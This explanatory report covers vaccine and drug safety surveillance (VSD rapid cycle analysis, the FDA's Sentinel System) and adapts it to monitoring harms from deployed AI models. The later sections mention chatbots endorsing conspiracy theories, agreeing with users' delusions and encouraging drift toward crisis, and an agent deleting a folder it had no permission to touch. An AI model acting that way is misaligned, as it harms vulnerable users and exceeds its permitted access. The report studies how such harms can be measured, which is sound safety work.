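Analysts then look at the time between vaccination and illness. A temporal scan statistic searches the weeks after vaccination for a period with unusually many cases, and adjusts for the number of periods searched. Cases caused by the vaccine tend to cluster on certain days, while coincidental cases should be spread evenly. Finding no cluster is weaker evidence against a side effect when there are few cases.

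The next steps are to adjust for other differences and try another comparison group. RotaTeq, a newer rotavirus vaccine, produced two signals for bleeding in the digestive tract. The first disappeared after the team adjusted better for age. For the second, the team compared RotaTeq with other vaccines given in the same period and found no difference in risk. The background rate had probably changed over time. The same problem had appeared in the VSD's pilot work, when an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its milder replacement. Davis says the health plans had most likely improved their recording of seizures over the years, enough to reverse the true result.

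Chart review, in which clinicians read each case's full medical record, comes later because it takes more work. It ruled out every case behind a signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome after Menactra. If doubt remains, the team can check other databases or run a new study.

Some false signals arise by chance. One adult developed appendicitis when only 25 people in the group had received the HPV vaccine. The expected count was about 0.009, so the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) was 3.73, just above the critical value of 3.68. Nearly two years later, there were 19 cases against 16.4 expected, and the LLR was 0.2. Requiring at least two events before signaling, as in the RSV analysis, would have prevented this signal.

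Lieu attributes three of the nine false signals to chance, two to miscoding, and one each to an inappropriate comparison group, sparse historical data, a change over time and age. Eight of the nine are described here. They don't match Lieu's tally exactly, because the RotaTeq and MMRV allergy signals both look like changes over time and Lieu counts only one.

If each of 30 pairs had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would expect about 1.5 false alarms, so three false signals from chance are consistent with that rate. The other six came from problems that the MaxSPRT does not correct. Yih and colleagues say the VSD has since fixed some of the causes and that others are unavoidable in any such system.

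### Febrile seizures after the combined MMRV vaccine

The one real signal concerned MMRV, which regulators licensed in September 2005. It combined the MMR and varicella vaccines so that toddlers could get one shot instead of two. The CDC's vaccine advisory committee at first recommended it over separate shots.

There were already reasons to watch for seizures. In trials, MMRV had caused more fever and rash 5 to 12 days after the first dose than the separate shots had. The MMR vaccine was known to cause about one extra febrile seizure per 3,000 to 4,000 doses. The trials were too small to show whether MMRV caused more seizures than that.

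Nelson (2016), in *Connecting the data to the science*, recounts what happened next. The VSD monitored children aged 12 to 23 months and compared them each week with children who had received MMR in earlier years. A seizure signal appeared after 43,353 doses of MMRV, and the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The team then compared MMRV with separate shots given in the same period and reviewed medical charts to confirm the seizures. The final analysis included 83,107 doses of MMRV and 376,354 pairs of separate shots:

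| | Result for days 7 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Relative risk of febrile seizure, before chart review | 1.98 (95% interval 1.43–2.73) |
| Relative risk after allowing for chart review | 2.04 (95% interval 1.44–2.90) |
| Extra seizures per 10,000 doses | 4.3 (95% interval 2.6–5.6) |

There is about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children who get MMRV instead of separate shots. The signal therefore came after about 19 extra seizures among VSD members. Since the VSD covered about 1.7% of young US children, there may have been about 1,100 extra seizures across the country by then.

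In February 2008 the advisory committee withdrew its preference for MMRV, based on the VSD result and early data from a study sponsored by the manufacturer, Merck, at another health plan. In June 2009 it recommended separate shots for the first dose unless parents preferred MMRV after hearing about the risks. For the second dose, the committee preferred MMRV.

Researchers later replayed the data with other methods to see which would have signaled first:

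| Method | MMRV doses at signal | Estimate at signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original VSD surveillance, historical comparison | 43,353 | relative risk about 2 |
| Sequential test of the risk difference, children vaccinated in the same period | 17,321 | relative risk 2.86 |
| Sequential logistic regression, children vaccinated in the same period | 48,233 | odds ratio 2.37 |

The second method needed fewer than half as many doses as the original surveillance, but its estimate of the relative risk was well above the final 1.98. Both replays used data from four sites in the FDA's Sentinel System, and the researchers already knew which harm to look for, so the results are only a rough guide to how quickly the methods would detect a harm in live use.

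Nelson credits the success partly to how well the question suited monitoring. The children were healthy, the date of vaccination was certain, and a seizure is sudden and frightening enough that parents seek care. At least 95% of the recorded seizures proved to be real. Gandhi and colleagues similarly note that exposure to vaccines is brief, harms usually appear soon afterwards, and large numbers of healthy people are vaccinated within months. They found no published study from 2018 to mid-2024 that used rapid cycle analysis for a drug.

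### Menactra and Guillain-Barré syndrome

Surveillance can also be useful when it finds no signal. By summer 2005, soon after Menactra came into routine use, VAERS had received four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. By January 2007 there were 19 reports of cases that began within six weeks of vaccination, according to MDedge. The VSD was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase in the syndrome. Davis says this reassured federal agencies and helped vaccination continue nationally.

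The reassurance was limited because only 0.18 cases were expected in the first two years. Even if the risk had doubled, there would have been a 70% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, the data were compatible with a relative risk as high as about 17. With a twentyfold risk like RotaShield's, 3.6 cases would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none would have been under 3%. The VSD data therefore suggested that a harm on the scale of RotaShield's was unlikely, but they provided little evidence about a smaller one.

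A signal did appear later, when the vaccinated group had its fifth case against 0.97 expected. The LLR was about 4.2, higher than any critical value in the original study, and chance alone would produce five or more cases about 0.3% of the time. Yet when clinicians read the charts, they confirmed none of the five. Without the charts, the VSD would have had strong statistical evidence against a vaccine already under suspicion.

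Increases in Guillain-Barré syndrome are hard to detect even in larger databases. *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records* (Leite, 2018) tested the method for flu vaccine on British primary care records. The power to detect a less than fourfold increase in the syndrome was below 80%, and removing the delays in the data did not improve power significantly.

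### Shingrix and Guillain-Barré syndrome

Shingrix, a vaccine against shingles, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a signal is false. Early in its rollout, rapid cycle analysis signaled a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues cite this as an example of early bias and suggest that publicity and the unusual health of early recipients can produce such signals. But in March 2021 the FDA required a warning about the syndrome on the vaccine's label, after a study of Medicare patients found about three extra cases per million doses.

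These findings are compatible, because a signal can fade even when the vaccine really does raise the risk. In an invented example, coincidence produces 2 cases per million doses and the vaccine adds 3. The first 400,000 doses bring four cases, when coincidence would produce 0.8. The LLR is 3.24, above the critical value of 2.92 for a test that requires at least four events to signal and ends when the expected count reaches ten. The next 600,000 doses would produce three cases on average, but 42% of the time there would be two or fewer. The total would then be at most six cases against two expected, with an LLR of at most 2.59, below the critical value.

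Settling the question for an illness this rare requires a much larger population, and the FDA based its warning on data from one. Even so, the label change does not prove that the vaccine causes the syndrome.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

The VSD was slower to detect myocarditis than some simpler systems. According to the National Academies' *Case Studies* (2025), CDC staff reported no signal in January or March 2021. In February, Israel's health ministry began asking hospitals to report cases, most of which were in young men after their second dose. US military doctors diagnosed myocarditis in 23 men after 2.8 million doses, 20 of them after the second dose. On May 24, VAERS showed more reports than expected among people aged 16 to 24, but the VSD still showed no difference from expected rates.

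By June 12 the VSD's adjusted rate ratio was slightly above 1 for all ages, but it was 3.5 and statistically significant among people aged 12 to 39. The FDA added information about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets on June 25.

Suppose that coincidence would produce 30 cases of myocarditis among everyone vaccinated, three of them in people aged 12 to 39. If the vaccine raises the risk 3.5 times in that group and not at all in others, there will be 10.5 cases in the group on average and 37.5 in total. The same 7.5 extra cases then give very different results:

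| Group | Expected cases | Average observed | Ratio | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 30 | 37.5 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| Ages 12 to 39 | 3 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 5.65 |

An analyst who tested only the total would see nothing unusual. Testing each age group, sex and dose separately would reveal the harm, but four age groups, two sexes and two doses make 16 tests for every outcome. At a 5% significance threshold, those tests would produce an average of 0.8 false alarms for a harmless vaccine.

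In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026), researchers replayed monthly data on more than 43 million vaccinated people and tested each age group, vaccine type and dose separately. A signal for myocarditis appeared on September 30, 2021, among people aged 18 to 39 who had received an mRNA vaccine. There were 11 cases after the first dose, about seven times the expected number. Korea's disease agency did not recognize the link until March 2022. The researchers conclude that live monitoring could have led to earlier action, but the signal came three months after the FDA changed the fact sheets. They also acknowledge that Korean doctors had heard about the problem from abroad and may have diagnosed myocarditis more readily, which would make the signal appear sooner and stronger.

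The Korean study found no signal for heart attacks or for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel inflammation that served as its negative control. This is encouraging, but the test signaled only when the excess was above a preset margin, which makes false alarms less likely. Two of the signals for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, disappeared after an adjustment for monthly trends. The signals linking a protein-based vaccine to myocarditis were based on two cases each, although the Korean agency later accepted that link too.

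### The bivalent booster and stroke

In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced a VSD signal for ischemic stroke in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster, which targeted two versions of the virus. More strokes had occurred in the first 21 days after vaccination than in days 22 to 44. The agencies said that Medicare records, preliminary data from the Department of Veterans Affairs, VAERS, Pfizer's own reports and other countries' systems had not shown an increase, and they continued to recommend the booster.

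The stroke signal was probably false. A comparison between two periods can give a high ratio because the first had unusually many strokes or because the second had unusually few, and only an excess in the first suggests harm. Comparison with an outside rate can help show which happened. Strokes are common enough in older people that several large databases could check the result quickly, which was not possible for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

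### What one real signal in ten means

The audit's positive predictive value of 10% depends on the number of real harms there were to find as well as the quality of the test. Suppose that one of the 30 pairs was a real harm. A test that always detected it, and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 29, would raise about 1.45 false signals for each real one, a positive predictive value of about 41%. Even a well-calibrated system would therefore have raised more false signals than true ones, but the actual system did worse. RotaTeq and bleeding signaled twice, so up to eight of the 29 harmless pairs (28%) signaled at least once. In the H1N1 study, the MaxSPRT with a historical comparison had a false-alarm rate of 18% for negative controls.

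The share of false signals also changes with the vaccines and outcomes under study. Later VSD surveillance produced more of them. During the 2009–10 season, an H1N1 flu vaccine signaled for Bell's palsy in adults. *H1N1 and seasonal influenza vaccine safety in the vaccine safety datalink project* (2011) attributes the signal largely to season, since the adjusted odds ratio was 1.26 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.63). That interval is consistent with no effect, but also with a 60% increase in the odds. A newer HPV vaccine produced four unexpected signals in 838,991 doses, and investigators confirmed none of them, according to Physician's Weekly. But the VSD also detected real harms, including Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine and myocarditis in young adults.

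The audit also does not measure how many harms the system missed. The nine false signals came to light because a signal gives investigators a reason to look for errors, such as a wrong background rate. A background rate that is too high can hide a harm without raising a signal, so nobody has the same reason to check it.

Follow-up makes it tolerable that only one signal in ten is true, but many published analyses omit this step. Of the 18 rapid cycle studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not evaluate their signals with a stronger study design. If most signals are false, a reader of such a study has little basis for deciding whether the vaccine caused the suspected harm.

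If ten investigations are needed to find one real harm, investigating a signal is worthwhile when missing a real harm would be more than ten times as bad as doing an investigation. The MMRV signal easily meets that condition. If all of the roughly 4 million children born in the United States each year received MMRV as their first dose, there would be about 1,700 extra febrile seizures a year. Most febrile seizures do no lasting damage, but they frighten parents and send children to emergency departments. An investigation takes a few analysts and clinicians weeks or months, largely using data they already have.

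If a signal alone were enough to suspend a vaccine, however, nine suspensions in ten would withhold a safe product and leave people exposed to the disease. In the audited years, the VSD avoided this by checking signals itself first, and it told outside bodies about only one of the ten. This spares the public false alarms, but if a signal is real, people keep getting the vaccine during the checks. The agencies instead announced the stroke signal before the investigation was over and advised people to keep getting the booster in the meantime.

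## Sentinel: planned queries across pooled health data

Every week, VSD analysts test a short list of outcomes in data on about 12 million people. The FDA's Sentinel System covers about ten times as many people, and FDA staff mostly use it to answer one question at a time, usually about a drug.

### One program, many databases

Insurers and health systems record diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions in different formats. Each organization in Sentinel, called a data partner, converts its records into a common data model, a shared layout in which a prescription or a hospital stay looks the same everywhere. The partner then uses a program to check more than 900 features of the converted data and deals with any errors before analysts use it.

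The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), which the center prepared with the FDA, describes how a query works:

1. Analysts choose the drug, the comparator, the diagnosis codes that count as the event, and the risk window.
2. The operations center sends the same program to the partners.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns only summary results, such as the number of users and events.
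4. The center combines the results into one report for the FDA.

Each partner keeps its own patient records throughout. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of the class of blood thinners that includes dabigatran, used records held by five partners: four national commercial insurers and one state Medicaid program.

Combining the results takes some care. In this invented example, two insurers return counts for a new drug and an older one:

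| | New drug: events / years of use | Older drug: events / years of use | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 30 / 10,000 | 4 / 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Insurer B | 12 / 2,000 | 40 / 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Simple total | 42 / 12,000 | 44 / 12,000 | 0.95 |

The new drug looks harmless in the totals because Insurer B has sicker members and few of them take it, but its rate is 50% higher at both insurers. Analysts avoid this error by comparing the drugs within each partner and then combining the ratios. Competing AI developers could use the same arrangement to answer a shared question without handing over their users' conversations, but they would first have to agree on a common format.

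As of April 2024, 128.7 million people were enrolled and adding new data. The whole database held 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers. There are more identifiers than people in the United States, probably because many people get a new one when they change insurers. The average identifier has only about 3.5 years of data, which makes it hard to detect harms that take a decade to appear.

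### The legal test

The 2007 law behind Sentinel was the FDA Amendments Act, and the FDA announced the system's full-scale operation in 2016.

The act also gave Sentinel a role in drug approval. Under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after its drug reaches the market. It must first find that adverse event reports and Sentinel's core data and programs, called the Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA) system, will not be enough to assess the risk. To order a clinical trial, it must also find that an observational study would not be enough. If ARIA can answer the question, the FDA does the study itself.

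By the end of 2024, the FDA had found ARIA sufficient for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs. From 2022 to 2024 alone, it found ARIA insufficient for 134 safety concerns, 125 of them before approval. Because the first count covers all years and the second only three, the FDA has found ARIA sufficient for at most about one concern in six.

The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons. Leaving out searches for unexpected harms in pregnancy, which raise their own difficulties, the main ones were:

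| Reason ARIA was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| No structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes cannot identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody has validated a set of codes for the condition | 25 |
| The study needs information from doctors' notes | 25 |
| Too little observation time per patient | 25 |
| The study needs a link to another data source | 21 |
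| Too few patients | 3 |

Some concerns appear in several rows. The FDA was hindered far more often by being unable to tell from insurance claims who had suffered the harm or how ill they had been beforehand than by the size of the database, which was almost never the problem. An AI developer with billions of logged tasks but no record of what happened to the user would have a similar problem.

The FDA's standard can be strict. Eight of the concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers had already validated a way to find it in claims, with a positive predictive value of 90%. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, who were the ones taking the drugs. Multiple sclerosis also damages the brain's white matter, so doctors can mistake one disease for the other, and a method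 that works in general may do worse in these patients.

Some gaps in the data are closing. A link to the National Death Index raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to about 82 million. The FDA has also built a smaller database that joins claims to medical records. After the FDA judged that ARIA could not identify acute pancreatitis well enough, analysts used this database to study the condition in patients taking SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, and concluded that an increase in risk was unlikely. The commercial part of the database covers about 21 million people, so it is less useful for rare harms.

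### Checking a named concern

Most Sentinel safety studies begin with a suspicion raised elsewhere. In 2019, data from a registry of pregnant women who had taken modafinil or armodafinil, which treat narcolepsy, suggested that their babies had heart malformations more often than babies in a program that tracks birth defects in Atlanta. The registry was small, and women who take these drugs may differ from other mothers in ways that affect the risk. Two Sentinel analyses found no association between the drugs and heart malformations, and one in 2022 found none with other malformations.

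Sentinel can also help show how common a side effect is, which a single case report can't, because its data include how many patients took the drug. The FDA had found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker prescribed to treat the infant's benign growth of blood vessels. Sentinel analysts measured how many children took beta-blockers and how often low blood sugar followed. The FDA combined these results with spontaneous reports, published cases and poison center data, and added a warning to the labels of the whole class.

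### Searching without a named concern

The 2007 law also requires the FDA to look for harms that nobody suspects. An analyst who tests 5,000 diagnoses at the 5% level will get about 250 false alarms for a harmless drug. Real harms can also be hard to see, because doctors may record the same bowel problem under several codes, none of which shows a clear excess on its own.

The tree-based scan statistic deals with both problems. Analysts arrange the diagnoses in a hierarchy, with specific conditions as the leaves and broader groups as the branches. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, paralytic ileus, a bowel that stops moving, is a leaf, and diseases of the digestive system form one of the largest branches. Software then tests every leaf and every branch. Suppose that the drug's users have C events in total, of which c fall on one branch where E would be expected.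 The statistic, in a form equivalent to the one in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods*, is

LLR = c × ln(c/E) + (C − c) × ln[(C − c)/(C − E)]

when c is greater than E, and zero otherwise. It measures how much better the data fit a higher risk on that branch than the same risk everywhere.

Suppose there are 1,000 events, and four related bowel codes have 10 events each against 4 expected. Each code alone has a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 3.2. Chance produces an excess that large for a given code about 0.8% of the time, so a search through 5,000 codes would turn up as many as 40 such excesses. The branch containing all four codes has 40 events against 16 expected and an LLR of 12.9. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 4 million tries.

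To set the threshold, the software distributes the 1,000 events across the tree at random, in proportion to the expected counts, and records the highest LLR anywhere on the tree. It repeats this thousands of times. The real data produce an alert if their highest LLR exceeds the highest value in 95% of the random datasets. Because the highest value can come from any branch, the 5% chance of a false alert applies to the whole search, whereas in the VSD's weekly analysis it applied to each outcome separately.

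Testing many groups at once lowers statistical power. An analyst who checks one named outcome at the 5% level needs about 9 expected cases for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. An analyst who tests 5,000 groups needs a p-value near 1 in 100,000, so detecting the same harm takes about 38 expected cases, roughly four times as many.

The correction also does nothing about systematic error, so analysts combine the scan with propensity scores or a self-controlled design.

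### What the searches have found

The FDA tried the scan in 2022 on three drugs, each with at least 25,000 new users. The scans covered every diagnosis except cancers and pregnancy outcomes.

- Semaglutide, for diabetes and weight loss, produced alerts for nausea, diarrhea and constipation, which are known side effects, and for obesity and sleep apnea, which are common among the people who take it.
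- Erenumab, for migraine, produced alerts for constipation, headache, pneumonia, COVID-19 and a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels, among others. Analysts looked through the histories of patients in the last group and saw little reason to suspect the drug.
- Filgrastim-sndz, which raises the number of white blood cells, produced a few alerts, mostly for muscle and bone symptoms.

None of these became a new signal. The FDA then made the scans routine and ran them on other widely used drugs, including treatments for eczema, psoriasis, flu and HIV. Across the program, two analyses have produced alerts that entered the FDA's formal process for new signals, and the agency closed both at the first stage.

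The semaglutide result shows that the scan can detect real effects, at least common ones, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect rare harms. A diagnosis that appeared in none of 25,000 users could still affect as many as 1 in 8,300 users.

European experience is similar. In the pilot on British primary care records, reviewers dismissed most of the roughly 500 flags at the first check. A closer look at some of the rest revealed only delayed diagnoses and prescriptions that doctors should not have written. Norén and colleagues, who cite the 2.9% figure for signals based on epidemiological data, found surprisingly few public examples of regulatory action that resulted from routine searches of health records for drug harms.

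One explanation is that a spontaneous report exists because a doctor or patient thought the drug might be to blame. Health records contain every diagnosis, whether or not anyone suspected the drug, so they include far more coincidental links between drugs and diagnoses.

### How often the results matter

The FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. The results contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications for approval. The FDA concluded that it didn't need to act after 17 of the studies. Some of the 86 concerned research methods or public health, so four label changes is a better record than it looks. But these counts come from Sentinel's operator, and "contributed" can mean that the decision rested mostly on other evidence.

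The FDA also uses Sentinel for only a small share of the signals it considers. In those three years, it used Sentinel to evaluate 11 signals that arose after approval. The FDA's public list of potential signals grew by about 50 a year from 2008 to 2019. If that pace continued, the agency used Sentinel for fewer than one in ten.

Counting label changes leaves out decisions to relax a rule. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and from 2015 an FDA safety program required doctors to document regular blood tests. Sentinel analysts measured how often patients were tested and how often they had this loss of white blood cells. In November 2024 an advisory committee that had seen these and other data voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary, and the program ended in June 2025.

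### Sentinel in 2026

The FDA plans to replace the design described above with Sentinel 3.0, which would keep the data on one central platform. FDA staff described the plan to drug industry negotiators at a November 2025 meeting, according to the minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). They asked for continued industry fees to maintain the system, with nothing extra for expansion. A central platform would let analysts work on the records directly, but insurers would lose the control they have now.

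In the meantime the old system continues under a bridge contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, according to Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026), a copy of a federal notice from March. The contract is meant to last until the FDA awards a new one by competition (SamSearch, *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract*, 2026). In March the FDA was still researching the market for a version led by a data broker (SamSearch, *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research*, 2026).

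### Why weekly tests suit vaccines better than drugs

Sentinel's programs can repeat a comparison as new data arrive, but rapid cycle analysis remains a method for vaccines. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to vaccines having brief exposure, harms that appear quickly and many healthy recipients within a short time. Most drugs lack these features.

The risk window for a vaccine starts on the date of the dose. Drug exposure is harder to date, because a patient may take a drug for years, skip doses, or stop and switch to another, and claims record only that a pharmacy dispensed it. Investigators then have to choose a risk window by guessing how the drug causes harm.

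Weekly testing adds little when a harm takes years to develop, as lymphoma may, because there are no early cases to count. Four of the ten serious risks that the FDA was still studying in ARIA at the end of 2024, after judging the system sufficient to study them, were cancers.

Healthy recipients also make confounding by indication less likely, the problem behind the obesity alert for semaglutide.

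Slow uptake is the most practical obstacle. Children get vaccines as part of routine care, so doses of a new childhood vaccine add up quickly. By contrast, between 2022 and 2024 the FDA was following 12 drugs for which it had planned ARIA studies at approval. For seven of them, it was still waiting to see whether enough people would take the drug to make a study possible.

According to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, the tree-based scan has mostly been used for vaccine safety, even though it needs no weekly data. To demonstrate sequential testing for medicines, Sentinel's operators chose COVID-19 treatments, which came into use quickly and are taken for a short time. They judged the data and programs well suited to the task. Brown and colleagues' test of the MaxSPRT on old drug records also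 suggests that the statistics are not the main obstacle.

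## Exposure, adverse event and background rate for an AI model

A Sentinel query starts with a drug, a comparator, a set of diagnosis codes and a risk window. An AI developer has to choose an equivalent of each, and the field has no agreed definitions for them.

### What counts as one exposure

A vaccine dose is an obvious unit of exposure because a nurse gives it once, on a known date. AI use has at least four possible units, including the agent task, in which a model uses tools over many steps to do a job such as fixing a bug in a program.

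| Unit | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A failure within one reply, such as dangerous instructions | Heavy users dominate the count |
| Conversation | A failure that develops over many replies, such as growing agreement with a false belief | May be one message or thousands |
| User-week | Harm to a person, such as a worsening mental illness | Treats one question and 50 hours of use alike |
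| Agent task | Damage from actions, such as deleted files | May last a minute or several days |

The choice of exposure unit can change the result of a comparison. Suppose 1,000 users of an old version each send 35 messages a week, and five of them show signs of a crisis in four messages each. The rate is 20 in 35,000 messages. A new version encourages longer chats, so each user sends 70 messages a week, and the same five users still send 20 worrying messages in total. The rate per message has halved, but the same number of people show signs of a crisis. The user-week is therefore the better unit for harm to a person, and the task is the better unit for damage caused by an agent's actions.

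### Versions as brands and lots

Vaccine records usually give the manufacturer and the lot (batch) number, so investigators can check whether a harm comes from one brand or one bad batch. For AI, the model version corresponds to the brand, and the lot corresponds to everything else that affects the output: the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the user's messages), the tools the model can use, and the hardware and software that run it.

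A record of exposure to an AI model should identify the version as well as the product's name. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. According to an automated test, the updated version met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, against 27% for the version from two months earlier. Recording both as "GPT-5" would combine exposures to two very different products.

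A model's behavior can also change while its version stays the same. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate infrastructure bugs, though the problem looked like normal variation at first. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29.

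If a bug on some servers affects 2% of requests and makes some failure ten times as common in them, an analyst who expects 100 failures overall will see 118 on average. Random variation could easily hide that excess. If the log shows which servers handled each request, the analyst can look at the affected 2% alone and will find about 20 failures instead of the expected two.

Unannounced updates also invalidate the exposure count. A million tasks without a failure on last month's version give no upper bound on this month's failure rate, unless the analyst can argue that the change was irrelevant to the failure. At 10 million tasks a day, a new version collects plenty of exposures within a week. But a business customer that runs 10,000 tasks a week and edits its own system prompt weekly can't get the upper bound below 3 in 10,000 for any version of the prompt. Outside researchers are worse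 off, because they may not know that anything changed.

### Failures in the transcript and harms elsewhere

Some adverse events are visible in the log, such as when the model explains how to make a poison, agrees that the neighbors are reading the user's thoughts, or deletes a folder it had no permission to touch. For these events, the risk window is the task itself, and the log records the exact time. Other harms happen outside the log, such as a hospital admission, a lost job, or a software fault that surfaces a month later.

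Researchers who have only transcripts usually measure the risk of harm instead of harm itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The paper uses the word "potential" because a single transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Some users did report acting on a conspiracy theory that the model had endorsed, or regretting a message that it had written for them. These events are confirmed, but the transcripts include them only when users came back and mentioned them. Users also rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average, so a system that relied on complaints would miss many of them.

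The risk window for harm to a person is hard to set. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations, and whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages starting three months earlier. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports, and the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 that gave one. If the window is 12 months after any use, a person who chats every week never leaves it, and the analyst has no unexposed time to compare. A window of seven days after unusually heavy use would leave some unexposed time, but it rests on a guess about how the harm arises.

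Developers can't see hospital records, and hospitals can't easily find out about chatbot use, because patients often don't mention it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of young Americans, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and that 63.3% of those had told nobody. UCSF (2026) has announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, would like monitoring to eventually include health outcomes, but they expect privacy rules and separate data stores to make this difficult.

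### The classifier as a diagnosis code

Nobody can read 10 million transcripts a day, so an automated classifier has to find the failures. It serves the same purpose as a diagnosis code in insurance claims, and analysts need to know how often the classifier is right.

Suppose users give a model 10 million tasks a day, and one task in a million contains a certain serious failure. A classifier for this failure catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000.

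- Real failures: 10, of which the classifier flags 9
- False flags: 9,999,990 ÷ 10,000, or about 1,000
- Positive predictive value: 9 ÷ 1,009, or 0.9%

With a million harmless tasks for each failure, a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 false flags per failure. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because only 10 of every 1,010 flags would be real. To make half of the flags real, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate about 110-fold, to roughly one in 1.1 million. By contrast, at least 95% of the febrile seizures in the VSD's MMRV study were real.

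The poor predictive value also makes changes in the failure rate hard to detect. If the failure becomes twice as common, the daily number of flags rises from 1,009 to 1,018. Chance alone moves it by about 32 in either direction, so a single test at the 5% level would need about 11 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A 1% relative rise in the false-flag rate, perhaps because users discuss a news story, would add ten flags and look the same as a doubling.

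The remedy is the equivalent of chart review, in which people read all 1,009 flagged transcripts and discard the false ones. A doubling of real events then raises the count from 9 to 18, and one day's data would be enough to detect it about four times in five. A second automated check can do part of this work. If it kept 95% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, about 9 real flags and 10 false ones would remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful when both are language models reading the same text.

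A classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is lower for rarer events, so a published value doesn't carry over to them. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find conversations about mental health among 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Compared with human readers on a sample of 370, the model had a sensitivity of 87%, wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, and had a positive predictive value of 67%. These figures imply that about 10% of the sample was about mental health. For something that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a classifier with the same error rates would have a positive predictive value of 1.7%.

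The study's own figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the validation sample, but it flagged only 4.9% of the full collection under the researchers' broader definition. If its false positive rate was really 5%, false positives alone could account for all of the 4.9%. The classifier may have been more accurate on the full collection, or the researchers may have counted flags differently there.

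McBain and colleagues focused mainly on definitions. Counting any conversation that touched on mental health gave a rate of 4.9%, while counting only those in which a real person asked for help with a psychological problem gave 0.21%, a 23-fold difference. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreed criteria for "AI psychosis" would let regulators log cases much as they log the side effects of medicines. They also warn that a formal label could make the syndrome seem better established than the evidence supports. A surveillance system can avoid much of this problem because its case definition only has to be clear enough for two readers to count the same cases.

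### Signs of psychosis and suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

OpenAI published the best-known figures on mental health emergencies in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues apply these rates to a reported 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

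Everyone in OpenAI's count was using the product, so these numbers are not background rates. The 560,000 include people who would have been ill anyway, people whose illness the chatbot made worse, and perhaps some it made ill. The expected number has to come from somewhere else. In an invented example, 1 person in 200 has an active psychotic or bipolar illness, and 1 in 10 of them would show it in their messages in a given week. The expected share is then 0.05%, and OpenAI's 0.07% would be a 40% excess. If 1 in 5 would show it, the expected share is 0.10%, and ChatGPT would seem to protect people. Nobody has good figures for the share of people who are ill or the share of those who would show it.

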